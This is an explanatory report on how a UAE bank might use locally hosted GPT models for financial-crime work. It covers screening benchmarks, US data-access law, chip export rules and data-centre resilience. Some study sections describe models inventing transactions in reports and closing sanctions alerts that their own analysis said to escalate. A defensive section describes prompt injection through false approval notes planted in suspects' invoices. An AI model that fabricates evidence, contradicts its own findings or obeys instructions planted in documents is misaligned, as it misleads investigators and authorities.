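*Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) lists several uses for language models in financial crime work: summarising evidence, building timelines, finding links between people and companies, drafting case reports, and turning an investigator's question into a database search. For example, a GPT model could read forty invoices from a phone-parts company and point out that they add up to only half of its cash.

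A language model can also rank alerts, but not very well without help. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) compares several methods, mainly on 20,000 synthetic alerts modelled on the records of Spar Nord, a Danish bank.

| Method | Share of suspicious alerts it escalated | Share of escalated alerts that were suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 78% | 18% |
| Scoring model using figures for each alert | 66% | 42% |
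| Scoring model using the network of payments | 71% | 46% |
| Language model alone | 60% | 31% |
| Language model with selected evidence | 73% | 49% |
| The same, with extra checks on its reasoning | 75% | 53% |

The language model did worse than both scoring models until software gave it selected evidence on each alert, such as the bank's policies and similar past cases. That evidence could include scores from other software, so a bank should probably use both kinds of model. Even the best system failed to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts, though it may have marked some of them for further monitoring.

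### The cost of closing the wrong alerts

Suppose a bank's software raises 10,000 alerts, of which 500 are truly suspicious. A model closes 5,700 (60%) of the 9,500 false alerts and wrongly closes 10 (2%) of the 500 true ones. Investigators then have 4,290 alerts to read, of which 490 (11.4%) are true, compared with 5% before.

The bank needs to know both error rates because a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other. The first row below repeats the example above, and the other two show a bolder model and a more cautious one.

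| False alerts closed | True alerts closed | Alerts left | Share of those that are real | Real cases lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 4,290 | 11.4% | 10 |
| 90% | 10% | 1,400 | 32.1% | 50 |
| 20% | 0.2% | 8,099 | 6.2% | 1 |

Investigators would probably like the bolder model best, because they would get a third as many alerts as with the first model, and almost one in three would be real. The 50 lost cases would never reach them.

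To find lost cases, the bank has to re-examine a random sample of closed alerts. In the first example, the model closed 5,710 alerts, ten of which were real. If staff re-examined a tenth of the closed alerts, they would find one real case on average, but they would have about a 35% chance of finding none. The same check on the bolder model would almost certainly find at least one. The bank can therefore detect a bad model with a sample of this size, but it can't tell whether a fairly good one is losing five cases or fifteen. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten lost cases, staff would have to re-examine about 1,480 alerts.

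That would still save a lot of time. Human experts at TikTok Pay, TikTok's payment service, needed about 12 minutes for each name-screening case, according to *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). At that speed, reviewing 5,710 alerts would take about 1,140 hours, and re-examining 1,480 would take about 300.

The bank should also sample the alerts that its analysts close. If analysts wrongly close 4% of real cases, a model that wrongly closes 2% is an improvement.

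### Tests on sanctions screening

Sanctions lists are public, so researchers can test models on them without access to customers' records. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) compared fuzzy matching, the standard technique for scoring how similar two spellings are, with language models from four developers, none of which was OpenAI. The larger language models raised 92% fewer false alarms than the best fuzzy matching method and found 11% more true matches.

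Allen and Hatfield's test used company names and street addresses from ten countries whose main languages share the Latin alphabet. It included no personal names, so it provides little evidence of how the models would handle Arabic names with several Latin spellings, a common problem for Gulf banks. The larger models were also slow, taking about three minutes for 400 comparisons that fuzzy matching finished in seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield cut the models' time by 45%, with no loss of accuracy, by using them only for uncertain cases. A bank would need a similar arrangement for payments, but it has more time when someone opens an account.

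Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, used real entries from sanctions lists and other public registers, and asked whether two entries described the same person, company or ship. They tested GPT-5.2 Pro, a stronger version of a model that OpenAI runs in the UAE. On a standard score that combines both kinds of error, it reached 98.5%, compared with 91.3% for a rule-based matcher. But the two systems made different mistakes:

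- Per 1,000 pairs, the rules wrongly matched 141 and missed 4 true matches.
- GPT-5.2 Pro wrongly matched 13 and missed 10.

A compliance officer might reasonably prefer the system with the lower score, because a missed match can mean doing business with a sanctioned person. The difference in misses is uncertain, since GPT-5.2 Pro was tested on only 800 pairs. The language models tended to fail when the two names were in different alphabets, or when they treated a small error in a date as proof that two people were different.

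#### A test with a written bank policy

In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) studied a task closer to an analyst's daily work. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, took 7,103 entries for people on the British and EU sanctions lists and invented 12,200 customers, of whom 1,200 were listed people with altered names or slightly altered birth dates. Fuzzy matching raised the alerts, and three open-weight models then decided which to close. A written policy allowed them to close an alert only if the birth dates clearly conflicted or the names were really different.

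The simplest alternative was a rule that closed an alert only when the dates conflicted. The table leaves out 21 listed people because Huyut's software had mistakenly given them the wrong birth dates.

| Method | Listed people wrongly cleared, out of 1,097 | Innocent customers sent for investigation, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 21 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 7.0 |
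| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 0.6 |

With the 21 people included, all three models passed the safety test that Huyut had registered in advance, but they all failed without them. He found the mistake because the date rule, which should have been perfect, appeared to miss some listed people.

The models had different weaknesses. DeepSeek mostly treated small date differences as conflicts, although they weren't conflicts under the policy. Gemma mostly took variants of the same name for different names. Qwen usually analysed the case correctly but closed the alert anyway. Huyut suggests, but didn't test, a combined system in which a fixed rule compares the dates and the model judges only the names.

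More listed people were missed before a model reviewed any alerts. Fuzzy matching raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200, so a GPT model that only reviews alerts couldn't find them. This was mostly because fuzzy matching didn't link Turkish spellings of Arabic names to other spellings, such as Abdurrahman to Abd al-Rahman. Those spellings matter to Emirates NBD because its subsidiary DenizBank is Turkish.

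#### A test on real cases

He and colleagues used 11,846 real cases from TikTok Pay, of which 156 were true matches. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, found 110 of them and wrongly flagged about 4,000 people. The researchers then built a system around it that could send questions to human experts and store their answers. With 1,000 questions, it found 139 matches. With 3,121, about one for every four cases, it found 147 and wrongly flagged about 1,400 people.

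Smith and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, which found 99% of the matches. At TikTok Pay, without help, it found 71%. The task at TikTok Pay was probably harder because customers give less information about themselves than official lists do, and because the right answer depended partly on the company's own rules. Emirates NBD would have to test a GPT model on the bank's own past alerts, since a model that scores well on public data may not score well on those alerts.

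### Tests on reports, investigations and regulatory questions

#### Drafting reports

A suspicious-activity report has to explain who did what, when and how, and why it looks suspicious. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues first had models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 write these reports from raw case data. The models wrote decent reports on simple cases. On complicated ones, they invented transactions and conversations even when told to add nothing, and correcting the drafts took as much time as the models had saved.

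Naik and colleagues then divided the work among several specialised AI agents, with automatic checks and an investigator to finish the report. They say the drafts were 70% complete on average and saved about 61% of investigators' time. They calculated both percentages from the opinions of six investigators, who rated the drafts 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 out of 5 for efficiency. The study shows that investigators found the drafts fairly useful, but it doesn't show how many hours the drafts saved.

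A model that both writes to customers and files internal reports could also reveal a secret report to the customer it concerns. *APPA* (2026), a paper on controlling information in AI agents, includes a test in which an agent must write to a customer about a support request and file an internal report on the same customer's suspicious payments. A bank can avoid most of this risk by using separate systems for the two jobs, so that the model that writes to customers never receives the investigation file.

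#### Longer investigations

An agent can also follow money through many accounts by itself. *AMLBench* (2026) tested this on real cryptocurrency cases with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI doesn't run in the UAE. A small case took 43 calls and 90,000 tokens, while the theft from the exchange Bybit took 354 calls and 7.13 million tokens. At GPT-5.5's launch price for input, the Bybit investigation would cost roughly $36. That is little for a major case, but a bank wouldn't want to spend it on each of 10,000 alerts. Cryptocurrency transfers are also largely public, whereas a bank can usually see only its own side of a payment.

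#### Questions about the rules

Compliance staff also need answers about regulations. *RIRAG* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of 27,869 questions built from the rules of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone with its own regulator, and a score that checks whether an answer includes every relevant obligation and contradicts none.

*Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that compliance questions are hard because the conditions for a duty are often in a different part of the text. In the CBUAE's outsourcing rules, for example, the duty to keep master records in the UAE and the exception for foreign banks' branches are in separate clauses. If the search software finds only the duty, the model will give a foreign branch a confident but wrong answer. *FinRegQA-EU*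 (2026), which covers EU rules, tells models to cite a specific provision for every claim. An employee can then check each claim, but the citations won't show whether the search missed a relevant clause.

### Silent Eight and what GPT models could add

Emirates NBD already has an AI supplier for alert review. In February 2024 the bank announced a partnership with Silent Eight, a Singapore company, after a trial that both companies described as successful (Emirates NBD, 2024). The trial used alerts from the bank's own screening system, according to Fintech News' *Emirates NBD partners with Singaporean AI financial crime platform*.

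Silent Eight (2024) says that its software automates the review, investigation and decision by imitating human reasoning, using records of past cases. The bank wanted to rely less on human investigators, cut costs and reduce the delays that false alerts cause, according to Seamless Xtra's *Emirates NBD partners with Silent Eight to automate alert disposition*. The parties' own claims and aims don't establish how many real matches the software closes. Software that learns from past decisions can also repeat analysts' mistakes, such as dismissing certain spellings too quickly.

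In May 2025 the bank added a second supplier, the British company Global Screening Services. Its system checks payments and trade transactions against sanctions lists, according to Varghese in *Emirates NBD pilots new AI compliance tech to reduce risks*.

The bank has two suppliers for screening, so it probably has more to gain from using GPT models in other work. The models could gather evidence on suspected money laundering, read trade documents, draft reports and answer questions about rules. They could also recheck alerts that Silent Eight's software had closed. Without batch processing in the UAE, the bank would have to send those alerts one at a time.

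The same version of GPT-5.5 with the same prompt should make about as many mistakes in the UAE as abroad. But location can affect what the prompt contains. If the bank sent prompts abroad without customers' consent, it would have to replace their names with codes, and sanctions screening depends on names. A model in the UAE could therefore do better because its prompts could include the names.

### Arguments for and against automation

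Volume and speed are the clearest reasons to automate. The system built by He and colleagues needed less than half a minute per case, even with no limit on the number of questions it could ask, while their human experts took 12 minutes. Early review also helps with real cases, since money is hard to recover a few days after it leaves the country.

A model should also be more consistent than a large team. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes manually written reports as subjective and uneven in quality. But a model can also repeat the same mistake, as DeepSeek did by making the same kind of date error in 20 of its 21 misses. The bank could correct such an error for every future case once it noticed, but a criminal who noticed first could exploit it repeatedly.

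#### Invented facts

A false transaction in a report could mislead the authorities about an innocent customer. The bank can reduce this risk by making the model cite a numbered piece of evidence for each claim and having an ordinary program check the citations, amounts and dates. In Torres and colleagues' test, the language model alone had rates of 11% for wrong figures and 14% for invented policies. With selected evidence and all the checks, these rates fell to 3% and 2%. An investigator still has to read the report before the bank files it, because a program can more easily confirm that a payment took place than that the payment was suspicious.

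#### Weak explanations

Qwen wrongly cleared 24 listed people. It had described 17 of them in terms that should have led it to escalate the alert, so a sensible explanation isn't enough. A program can catch such contradictions by comparing the model's stated findings with its decision.

It is harder to know whether the model's stated reason produced its decision. Torres and colleagues tested this by removing an important piece of evidence and running the model again. If the model had relied on that evidence, its answer should have changed. Their full system scored 76% on this measure, compared with 39% for the language model alone.

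#### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection is a greater danger here than in customer service, because the people under investigation write many of the documents. The phone-parts company could write on its invoices that the compliance department had already approved the supplier. Public accuracy scores may not cover such tricks, and Smith and colleagues explicitly excluded deliberate evasion from their test.

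The bank could have one model copy fixed details from each invoice, such as the date, amount and supplier, and give only those to the model that assesses the case. The false approval would then have no field to go in. The bank could also let a model that has read a customer's documents escalate an alert but never close one. This would give up some of the savings, but tricking the model would no longer be enough to end an investigation.

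#### Staff who trust the model too much

After a model has been right 200 times in a row, an analyst may stop checking it. He et al. warn that experts could come to rely on such a system and lose their skills. Requiring a person to approve every decision doesn't help much if that person approves everything without checking.

This could also become a legal problem. From July 2027, EU law will require "meaningful human intervention" in certain automated decisions about customers, as Huyut notes. This could affect DenizBank's Austrian and German operations. In the UAE, closing a sanctions alert hardly counts as the low-risk work that AI may do alone under the CBUAE's guidance.

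A second model can help show which decisions people should review. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a system for merging watchlists in which one model makes a decision and another looks for reasons it might be wrong. If they disagree, a person decides. This should work best with models from different developers, since the three in Huyut's test failed in different ways and two GPT models might miss the same errors.

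The bank can also test its staff directly by mixing old, solved cases into their work, some with a deliberately wrong recommendation from the model. If analysts approve many of the wrong recommendations, the bank will know that its human review isn't working. It could then have analysts record their own view of each case before they see the model's.

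## Who controls the models, the computers and access to the data

The GPUs that process Emirates NBD's requests will be in the UAE, but OpenAI will control the models. OpenAI is an American company, so US law can require it to hand over data it holds for the bank. The US government also decides who in the UAE may receive the most advanced chips.

Gulf News links the agreement to the growing availability of "sovereign AI" in the UAE. G42, the Abu Dhabi technology group at the centre of the country's AI plans, uses this loose term for a service it sells to governments and important industries. These customers use G42's computers but are supposed to keep as much legal and political control as if they owned everything themselves, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) reports that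 the minister, Omar Al Olama, has offered to help other countries with sovereign AI by sharing models developed in the UAE. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, calls sovereignty "a spectrum of growing autonomy" in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026).

Useful questions for a bank are where the computers are, who owns and runs them, which countries' laws can compel access to the data, and who can change or withdraw the model.

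### The computers and their owners

No published source names the data centre that will serve Emirates NBD. In November 2025, Middle East AI News' *OpenAI offers UAE data residency for enterprise customers* reported that OpenAI would store UAE customers' data in Microsoft Azure data centres in the country and might later use its own local infrastructure as demand grew. El Hamzawi told Al Bayan in September 2026 that inference runs on "dedicated" GPUs in the UAE. He could have meant GPUs reserved for OpenAI, for its UAE customers or just for inference, and he didn't say who owns them.

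Stargate UAE is the country's best-known AI project, so many people will assume that the bank will use it. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) explains that people often confuse it with the UAE-US AI Campus, a site near Abu Dhabi planned for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres. Stargate UAE is the first phase of that campus, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate it.

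The first 200 megawatts, a fifth of the cluster, have taken longer than some early reports suggested:

- In May 2025, the partners expected them to start in 2026, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). Middle East AI News later gave the first quarter of 2026.
- In May 2026, the UAE's ambassador to the United States said that the first advanced chips had arrived and that the 200 megawatts would start "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).
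- In August, Khazna Data Centers, which is putting up the buildings, said it had enclosed two of 100 megawatts each and would hand over capacity to customers this year. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reported this.
- In September, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported that the UAE was rethinking the wider campus because of the war with Iran.
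- In late October, The National still expected the first 200 megawatts this year but found it unclear how far the work had progressed.

By early December there was no clear public sign that the cluster was running. OpenAI had listed UAE inference in June, before Khazna handed over any capacity, so the service must have started on other computers, though it might move to Stargate UAE later.

The owner matters because whoever runs a data centre has physical access to the machines. Jesse Marks, who heads the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that the operator can in theory see what runs inside, which he calls the "panopticon effect". Encryption protects stored files from the operator, but the GPUs normally have to process unencrypted text.

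An engineer in San Francisco with an administrator's password may have more control over a GPU in the UAE than the company that owns the building it is in. Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) reports that Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, said in November that protection must extend to every supplier with remote access to a data centre's systems. By that standard, the bank needs to know who owns the building, who owns the GPUs and who can log in to them.

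### US orders for data in the UAE

The main US law on access to data stored abroad is the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) of 2018. It followed a drug investigation in which Microsoft refused to give US prosecutors emails stored in Ireland. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, and Congress passed the Act while the Supreme Court was considering the case. The Act requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. OpenAI very probably counts as such a provider.

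Whether the Act applies depends on who controls the data, so ownership of the building makes little difference. Even if an Emirati company owned the data centre and every GPU in it, OpenAI could still retrieve the data its own service had saved.

Suppose US investigators suspect a Dubai trading company of evading sanctions, and they learn that a compliance officer at its bank summarised its ownership papers in ChatGPT. They could proceed like this:

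1. They ask an American judge for a warrant and show probable cause to believe that the stored conversation contains evidence of a crime.
2. They serve the warrant on OpenAI in the United States. They don't need permission from the UAE.
3. They may also ask the judge to forbid OpenAI from telling the bank.
4. OpenAI hands over the conversation or asks the court to cancel or narrow the warrant.

A warrant has to concern a particular investigation, so the Act doesn't let the police browse a bank's records. Since 2017, the US Department of Justice has advised prosecutors to request data from the organisation that owns it before going to the cloud provider, unless this would harm the investigation. US intelligence agencies have separate powers with different rules.

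OpenAI could argue against a US disclosure order that conflicts with UAE law, but it might not succeed. The CLOUD Act created a special right to object, which applies only when disclosure would break the law of a country that has signed an agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain and Australia have signed one, but the UAE doesn't appear to have. OpenAI could still ask the judge to consider the UAE's bank secrecy rules under comity, an older doctrine that has courts weigh the interests of both countries. If the judge ordered disclosure anyway, OpenAI would have to break one country's law or the other's. Customers must acknowledge much the same risk in writing before a bank shares their data abroad.

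#### What OpenAI would have to hand over

OpenAI can't hand over a prompt it no longer has, even under a warrant. If the officer used ChatGPT Enterprise, her saved history would include the PDF, her question and the summary. If she used an API tool with Zero Data Retention, OpenAI would normally have no lasting copy of them. It would still have account and usage records, which might show that the bank's tool sent a long request at 2:10 p.m. but not which customer it was about. It would also have any files the bank had deliberately left in OpenAI's storage and any data kept under the exceptions to Zero Data Retention.

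Courts can also order a company to stop deleting data. In May 2025, an American judge in The New York Times' copyright case told OpenAI to keep ChatGPT and API output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said that the order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with Zero Data Retention. The company had no stored output from those API customers to preserve. Its duty to keep new data under the order ended that September.

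A bank can also use a key it manages itself to encrypt the data it stores with OpenAI, a feature OpenAI calls Enterprise Key Management. The bank keeps the key in a separate key service, which OpenAI's systems must use to decrypt the stored data. If the bank withdraws the key, OpenAI can no longer read that data. The CLOUD Act doesn't require a provider to be able to decrypt the data it stores.

Controlling the encryption key protects the bank less than it seems to, because OpenAI's systems must be able to unlock the data while the service is in use. A warrant could therefore force OpenAI to hand over readable text. The bank could withdraw the key in response only if it knew about the warrant, and a court might have ordered OpenAI not to tell it. OpenAI also works directly only with the key-management services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all American companies. A bank that uses another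 service has to copy its keys to one of these three.

The keys also protect only data that the API saves. Under Zero Data Retention, the API saves much less, so the keys matter mainly for files the bank chooses to store with OpenAI. Storing nothing there would be safer for the most sensitive work.

#### Orders to the bank itself

US authorities can sometimes get a UAE bank's records without going through OpenAI. Under a 2020 anti-money-laundering law, they can subpoena a foreign bank that has a correspondent account (an account one bank holds with another to make payments) in the United States. The subpoena can cover any account at the foreign bank, even if the records are abroad. Emirates NBD handles dollar payments, so it almost certainly has correspondent accounts with American banks.

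OpenAI therefore adds a second route to some of the same information. The bank would know about a subpoena addressed to itself and could contest it, but it might never hear about a warrant served on OpenAI.

### Changes to the model

OpenAI decides which models it runs in the UAE and when to retire them. Two of the three models on its November list for the UAE API have a date in their full names, such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23". A dated version should stay the same until OpenAI retires it, so a bank can test it once and rely on the results until then. The third model, GPT-5.6 Luna, has no date, so it is less clear whether the bank can prevent changes to it.

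OpenAI also closes whole services, such as its API for generating videos, which it shut down on 24 September 2026. The bank could negotiate a long notice period, but OpenAI doesn't give customers copies of its commercial models to run after the contract ends. The bank would keep its prompts, records and connecting software, but would have to test a replacement model for every use.

Governments can also force a withdrawal. The CBUAE can order the bank to end the contract, and foreign sanctions can make a supplier stop serving a customer. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, from email and other services after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court in India. There is no sign that Emirates NBD faces a similar threat, but the case illustrates that a customer can lose a service for legal reasons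 unrelated to where the computers are.

### American chip licences

OpenAI needs advanced GPUs to run its models in the UAE, and the United States controls exports of these chips. The current rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), took effect on 10 July 2026. It keeps the licence requirement for the UAE but exempts some recipients.

| Recipient in the UAE | Licence for advanced chips | End of the exemption |
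|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | Not required | No date |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Not required | 6 April 2027 |
| OpenAI, Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Not required | No date |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Required, unless the US approves the company | Not applicable |

Emirates NBD is in the last row, even though the Government of Dubai indirectly owns most of it. If the bank wanted to buy a rack of the newest Nvidia GPUs, the seller would need a licence, or the bank would have to apply for approval as a recipient. The US government promises a decision on such applications within 30 days. The bank probably doesn't count as a recipient of the chips when it uses OpenAI's GPUs remotely, so the rule makes it easier to use an American company's service than to buy the same hardware.

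The Federal Register text ends access to chips without licences on 6 April 2027 only for G42 and Core42, though some reports apply that date to the whole UAE. The rule governs the export of chips and their transfer between companies, so its expiry wouldn't switch off GPUs that were already running, but it could stop G42 from adding more. The effect on Emirates NBD depends on who owns the GPUs that serve it.

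G42 and Core42 can try to keep the exemption by becoming "U.S. companies" or by applying for a new approval. The rule doesn't define a US company. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that US ownership would "fatally compromise" G42's promise to customers that they are outside US law.

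Leber's objection already applies to Emirates NBD, because OpenAI is American whatever happens to G42. The promise may also be too strong today, since Core42 runs data centres in the United States, which could give American courts some power over it even under Emirati ownership.

US permission to export AI chips to the UAE has come with conditions. Microsoft's president said in late 2025 that the company had to meet "very strict conditions" for its UAE chips, according to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. In spring 2026, the State Department linked continued access to "demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

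The United States has been letting more chips into the Gulf. In 2025 it allowed the UAE to buy up to 35,000, and in November 2026 it approved 300,000 for Qatar, according to WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). A sudden cut-off therefore looks unlikely, though the US government would make that decision.

### Alternatives to OpenAI

Emirates NBD could run an open-weight model on its own machines or buy a model service from a UAE developer. Core42 developed Jais, which specialises in Arabic, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi developed K2 Think. The table compares the kinds of control each option would give the bank.

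| | OpenAI's UAE service | Open-weight model on the bank's machines | UAE developer's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | UAE, at an undisclosed site | The bank's own premises | UAE, if the contract requires it |
| Operator | OpenAI, perhaps with partners | The bank | The developer or its hosting company |
| Who could receive a US order for the data | OpenAI or the bank | The bank | The bank, and the developer if it falls under US jurisdiction |
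| Who can withdraw the model | OpenAI | The bank | The developer |
| Newest US chips | No licence needed | Licence or approval needed | No licence for G42 and Core42 until April 2027 |

The bank would have the most control if it ran the model itself. It could keep the same version for years, record everything the model did and disconnect the machines from the internet. The Emirati telecoms group e& already offers banks AI agents from the American company Emergence on local servers, including servers with no internet connection, according to Gokulan in *From banks to hospitals*. An American supplier with no access to a customer's machines has no customer data to hand over.

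#### Cost and upkeep

The bank pays for each request to OpenAI's service, but if it ran its own model, it would pay for the machines even when nobody used them. At the prices in the earlier example, a 30-page file costs about 18 cents with GPT-5.5 in the UAE and 0.7 cents with Luna. If the bank spent $1 million a year on servers, electricity and engineers (an invented figure), it would have to process about 5.7 million such files a year to bring its cost per file down to GPT-5.5's price. Matching Luna's price would take about 142 million files a year, and the bank would probably need more machines to process them.

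A bank of this size could reach the lower figure if it used agents that call a model dozens of times per task. But it would also have to install security updates, replace broken hardware, keep spare capacity for busy days and test each new model. Renting GPUs from an approved company in the UAE would remove some of this work and the need for a chip licence, but the bank would again depend on another company's computers.

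#### Capability

OpenAI's best models are stronger than open-weight ones, but the UAE service doesn't offer them. A fairer comparison is between the newest open-weight model and GPT-5.5 or Luna through the API. Emirates NBD hasn't published such a comparison, and which model is better probably depends on the task. Huyut's sanctions test suggests that open-weight models are good enough to help review alerts, but not to close them on their own.

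There is even less public evidence on how Jais and K2 Think would perform in a bank. Jais might handle informal Arabic better than a general model, and the bank could easily test this. K2 Think is a local model, but its developers built the first version on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The weights of Jais and K2 Think are public, so the bank could also run them itself.

Adnoc, the Abu Dhabi oil company, already had a system based on a 70-billion-parameter language model, developed with the UAE company AIQ, when it signed with OpenAI in November. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Adnoc will use OpenAI's platform to coordinate production and commercial work. This suggests that even a company with its own model expected to benefit from OpenAI's. The agreement is weak evidence of the quality of OpenAI's models, because the UAE is a large investor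 in OpenAI and there may also have been political and financial reasons for the agreement.

### The value of local processing

Supporters say that local inference gives customers more control over where their AI work happens, and Al Bayan reported in August that OpenAI made this argument. This benefits a UAE bank because the central bank's rules on consent and inspection become easier to meet and no third country's authorities can seize the machines. If OpenAI received a US warrant, it could also argue that the data was in the UAE and that UAE law protected it. That argument would be weaker if the data were in Virginia.

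Critics reply that running the models in the UAE doesn't give the bank control. The bank can't keep a model that OpenAI withdraws, see who at OpenAI has access to the machines or prevent a US court from ordering OpenAI to disclose stored data. These points are correct, but they are objections to calling the service "sovereign" more than to the service itself. The UAE government doesn't claim to be independent of the United States in this field. Its ambassador said in May that the country was "all in on American tech" and "not hedging".

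Soliman's idea of a spectrum describes the bank's position better than either slogan. The UAE service gives Emirates NBD and its regulator more control over the data than GPT models hosted in Europe or America would, but hardly any more control over the model.

The bank could also use different arrangements for different tasks. It could use OpenAI's service to explain failed card payments, where a leaked prompt would do limited harm and a replacement model would be easy to find. It could run an open-weight model itself to draft secret reports on suspicious customers, and accept somewhat weaker writing because an investigator has to check every report anyway.

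## What happens if data centres in the UAE fail

If the UAE computers that run its GPT models failed, Emirates NBD couldn't simply send requests to Europe, because many would contain customer data that needs special permission to leave the country. The bank would have to stop the service, give the work to people, or use another model in the UAE. UAE banks had to plan for such failures after March 2026, when Iranian drones knocked out much of Amazon's cloud service in the country.

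### Resilience and data residency

Operational resilience is a bank's ability to keep its essential services running during a disruption, or to restore them before the interruption does serious harm. Data residency concerns only where the bank's data is kept. A service that runs in a single building in Dubai can keep all its data in the UAE and still have very little resilience. Being able to switch to Frankfurt or Virginia would make the service hard to disrupt, but each switch to those sites would send data abroad.

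Inference should be easy to move in an emergency because the prompt contains what the model needs. Another copy of GPT-5.5 in Europe could answer it a few seconds later. But a bank that keeps inference in the UAE cannot use that option for customer data unless it already has the central bank's approval and the customers' written consent.

Spare computers inside the country can make up for part of this. Cloud companies usually divide a region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres far enough apart that a fire in one shouldn't affect the others. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many sites it uses in the UAE. Having several local sites protects well against a fire or a cut cable, but a war can damage them all in the same week.

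### The strikes of March 2026

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. At about 4:30 p.m. UAE time on 1 March, "objects" struck a data centre run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and started a fire, according to a company notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The authorities then cut power to two groups of AWS data centres, according to Reuters' *Amazon's AWS reports outage after UAE data centre struck by 'objects'* (2026).

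AWS later confirmed that drones directly hit two of its UAE facilities and that another strike damaged a site in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Water from firefighting added to the damage.

The company's view of the recovery got steadily worse:

- On 2 March, it expected repairs to take at least a day.
- On 30 April, it expected them to take several months and advised customers to move to other regions, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).
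- On 15 September, it announced that it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones, or only in Bahrain. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) quotes AWS as saying that the damage in Bahrain had exceeded what its spare capacity was designed to withstand.

By September, most customers had restarted in other regions from backups or data they could still reach, according to the AWS notice in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. A company that kept its only copy in the lost zone had no data to restart from.

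Digital services at some UAE banks went down in the first days of March, according to The National's *UAE banks and financial companies operating normally, central bank says* (2026). Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank (ADCB) restored its mobile banking after 48 hours. The central bank's governor said the country's banking and payment systems continued to operate with "full efficiency and stability", which may have been true of the national systems even though some customers couldn't use their bank's app.

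The strikes on AWS probably caused at least some of these outages, though there is little evidence for any particular bank. ADCB blamed a regional IT disruption and didn't say whether it was connected to AWS, according to Zawya's *UAE lender ADCB hit by technical glitch affecting users*. The Wall Street Journal reported more generally that banking apps in the region went down while Amazon helped customers move their data abroad (*The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, in Hindustan Times).

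According to the same article, AI data centres are a particular worry because they tend to be much larger than the sites the drones hit, which makes them easier targets, and because each gigawatt costs at least $50 billion. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened Microsoft and Oracle by name. Microsoft's UAE data centres stored OpenAI customers' content in 2025, and Oracle is due to help operate Stargate UAE. That cluster could give OpenAI a second local site, but OpenAI had not signed a lease by September.

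### Permission to use backup systems abroad

The CBUAE responded by relaxing its rules. It sent banks short-term no-objection certificates that let them move some data abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026), which cites the magazine The Banker. Bank executives told Unlock Blockchain, a news site about digital assets, that the CBUAE was reviewing each request to activate backup systems abroad individually. It named no preferred countries and didn't permanently change its policy. Some banks had asked for permission as a precaution, although the strikes hadn't affected their systems.

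Neither article explains whether the certificates replaced the written consent customers normally have to give, or whether they covered AI services. The executives were also anonymous, so the details are uncertain. But the arrangement seems to have lasted, since the Journal reported in September that the UAE was still allowing some organisations to keep data abroad while Amazon made repairs.

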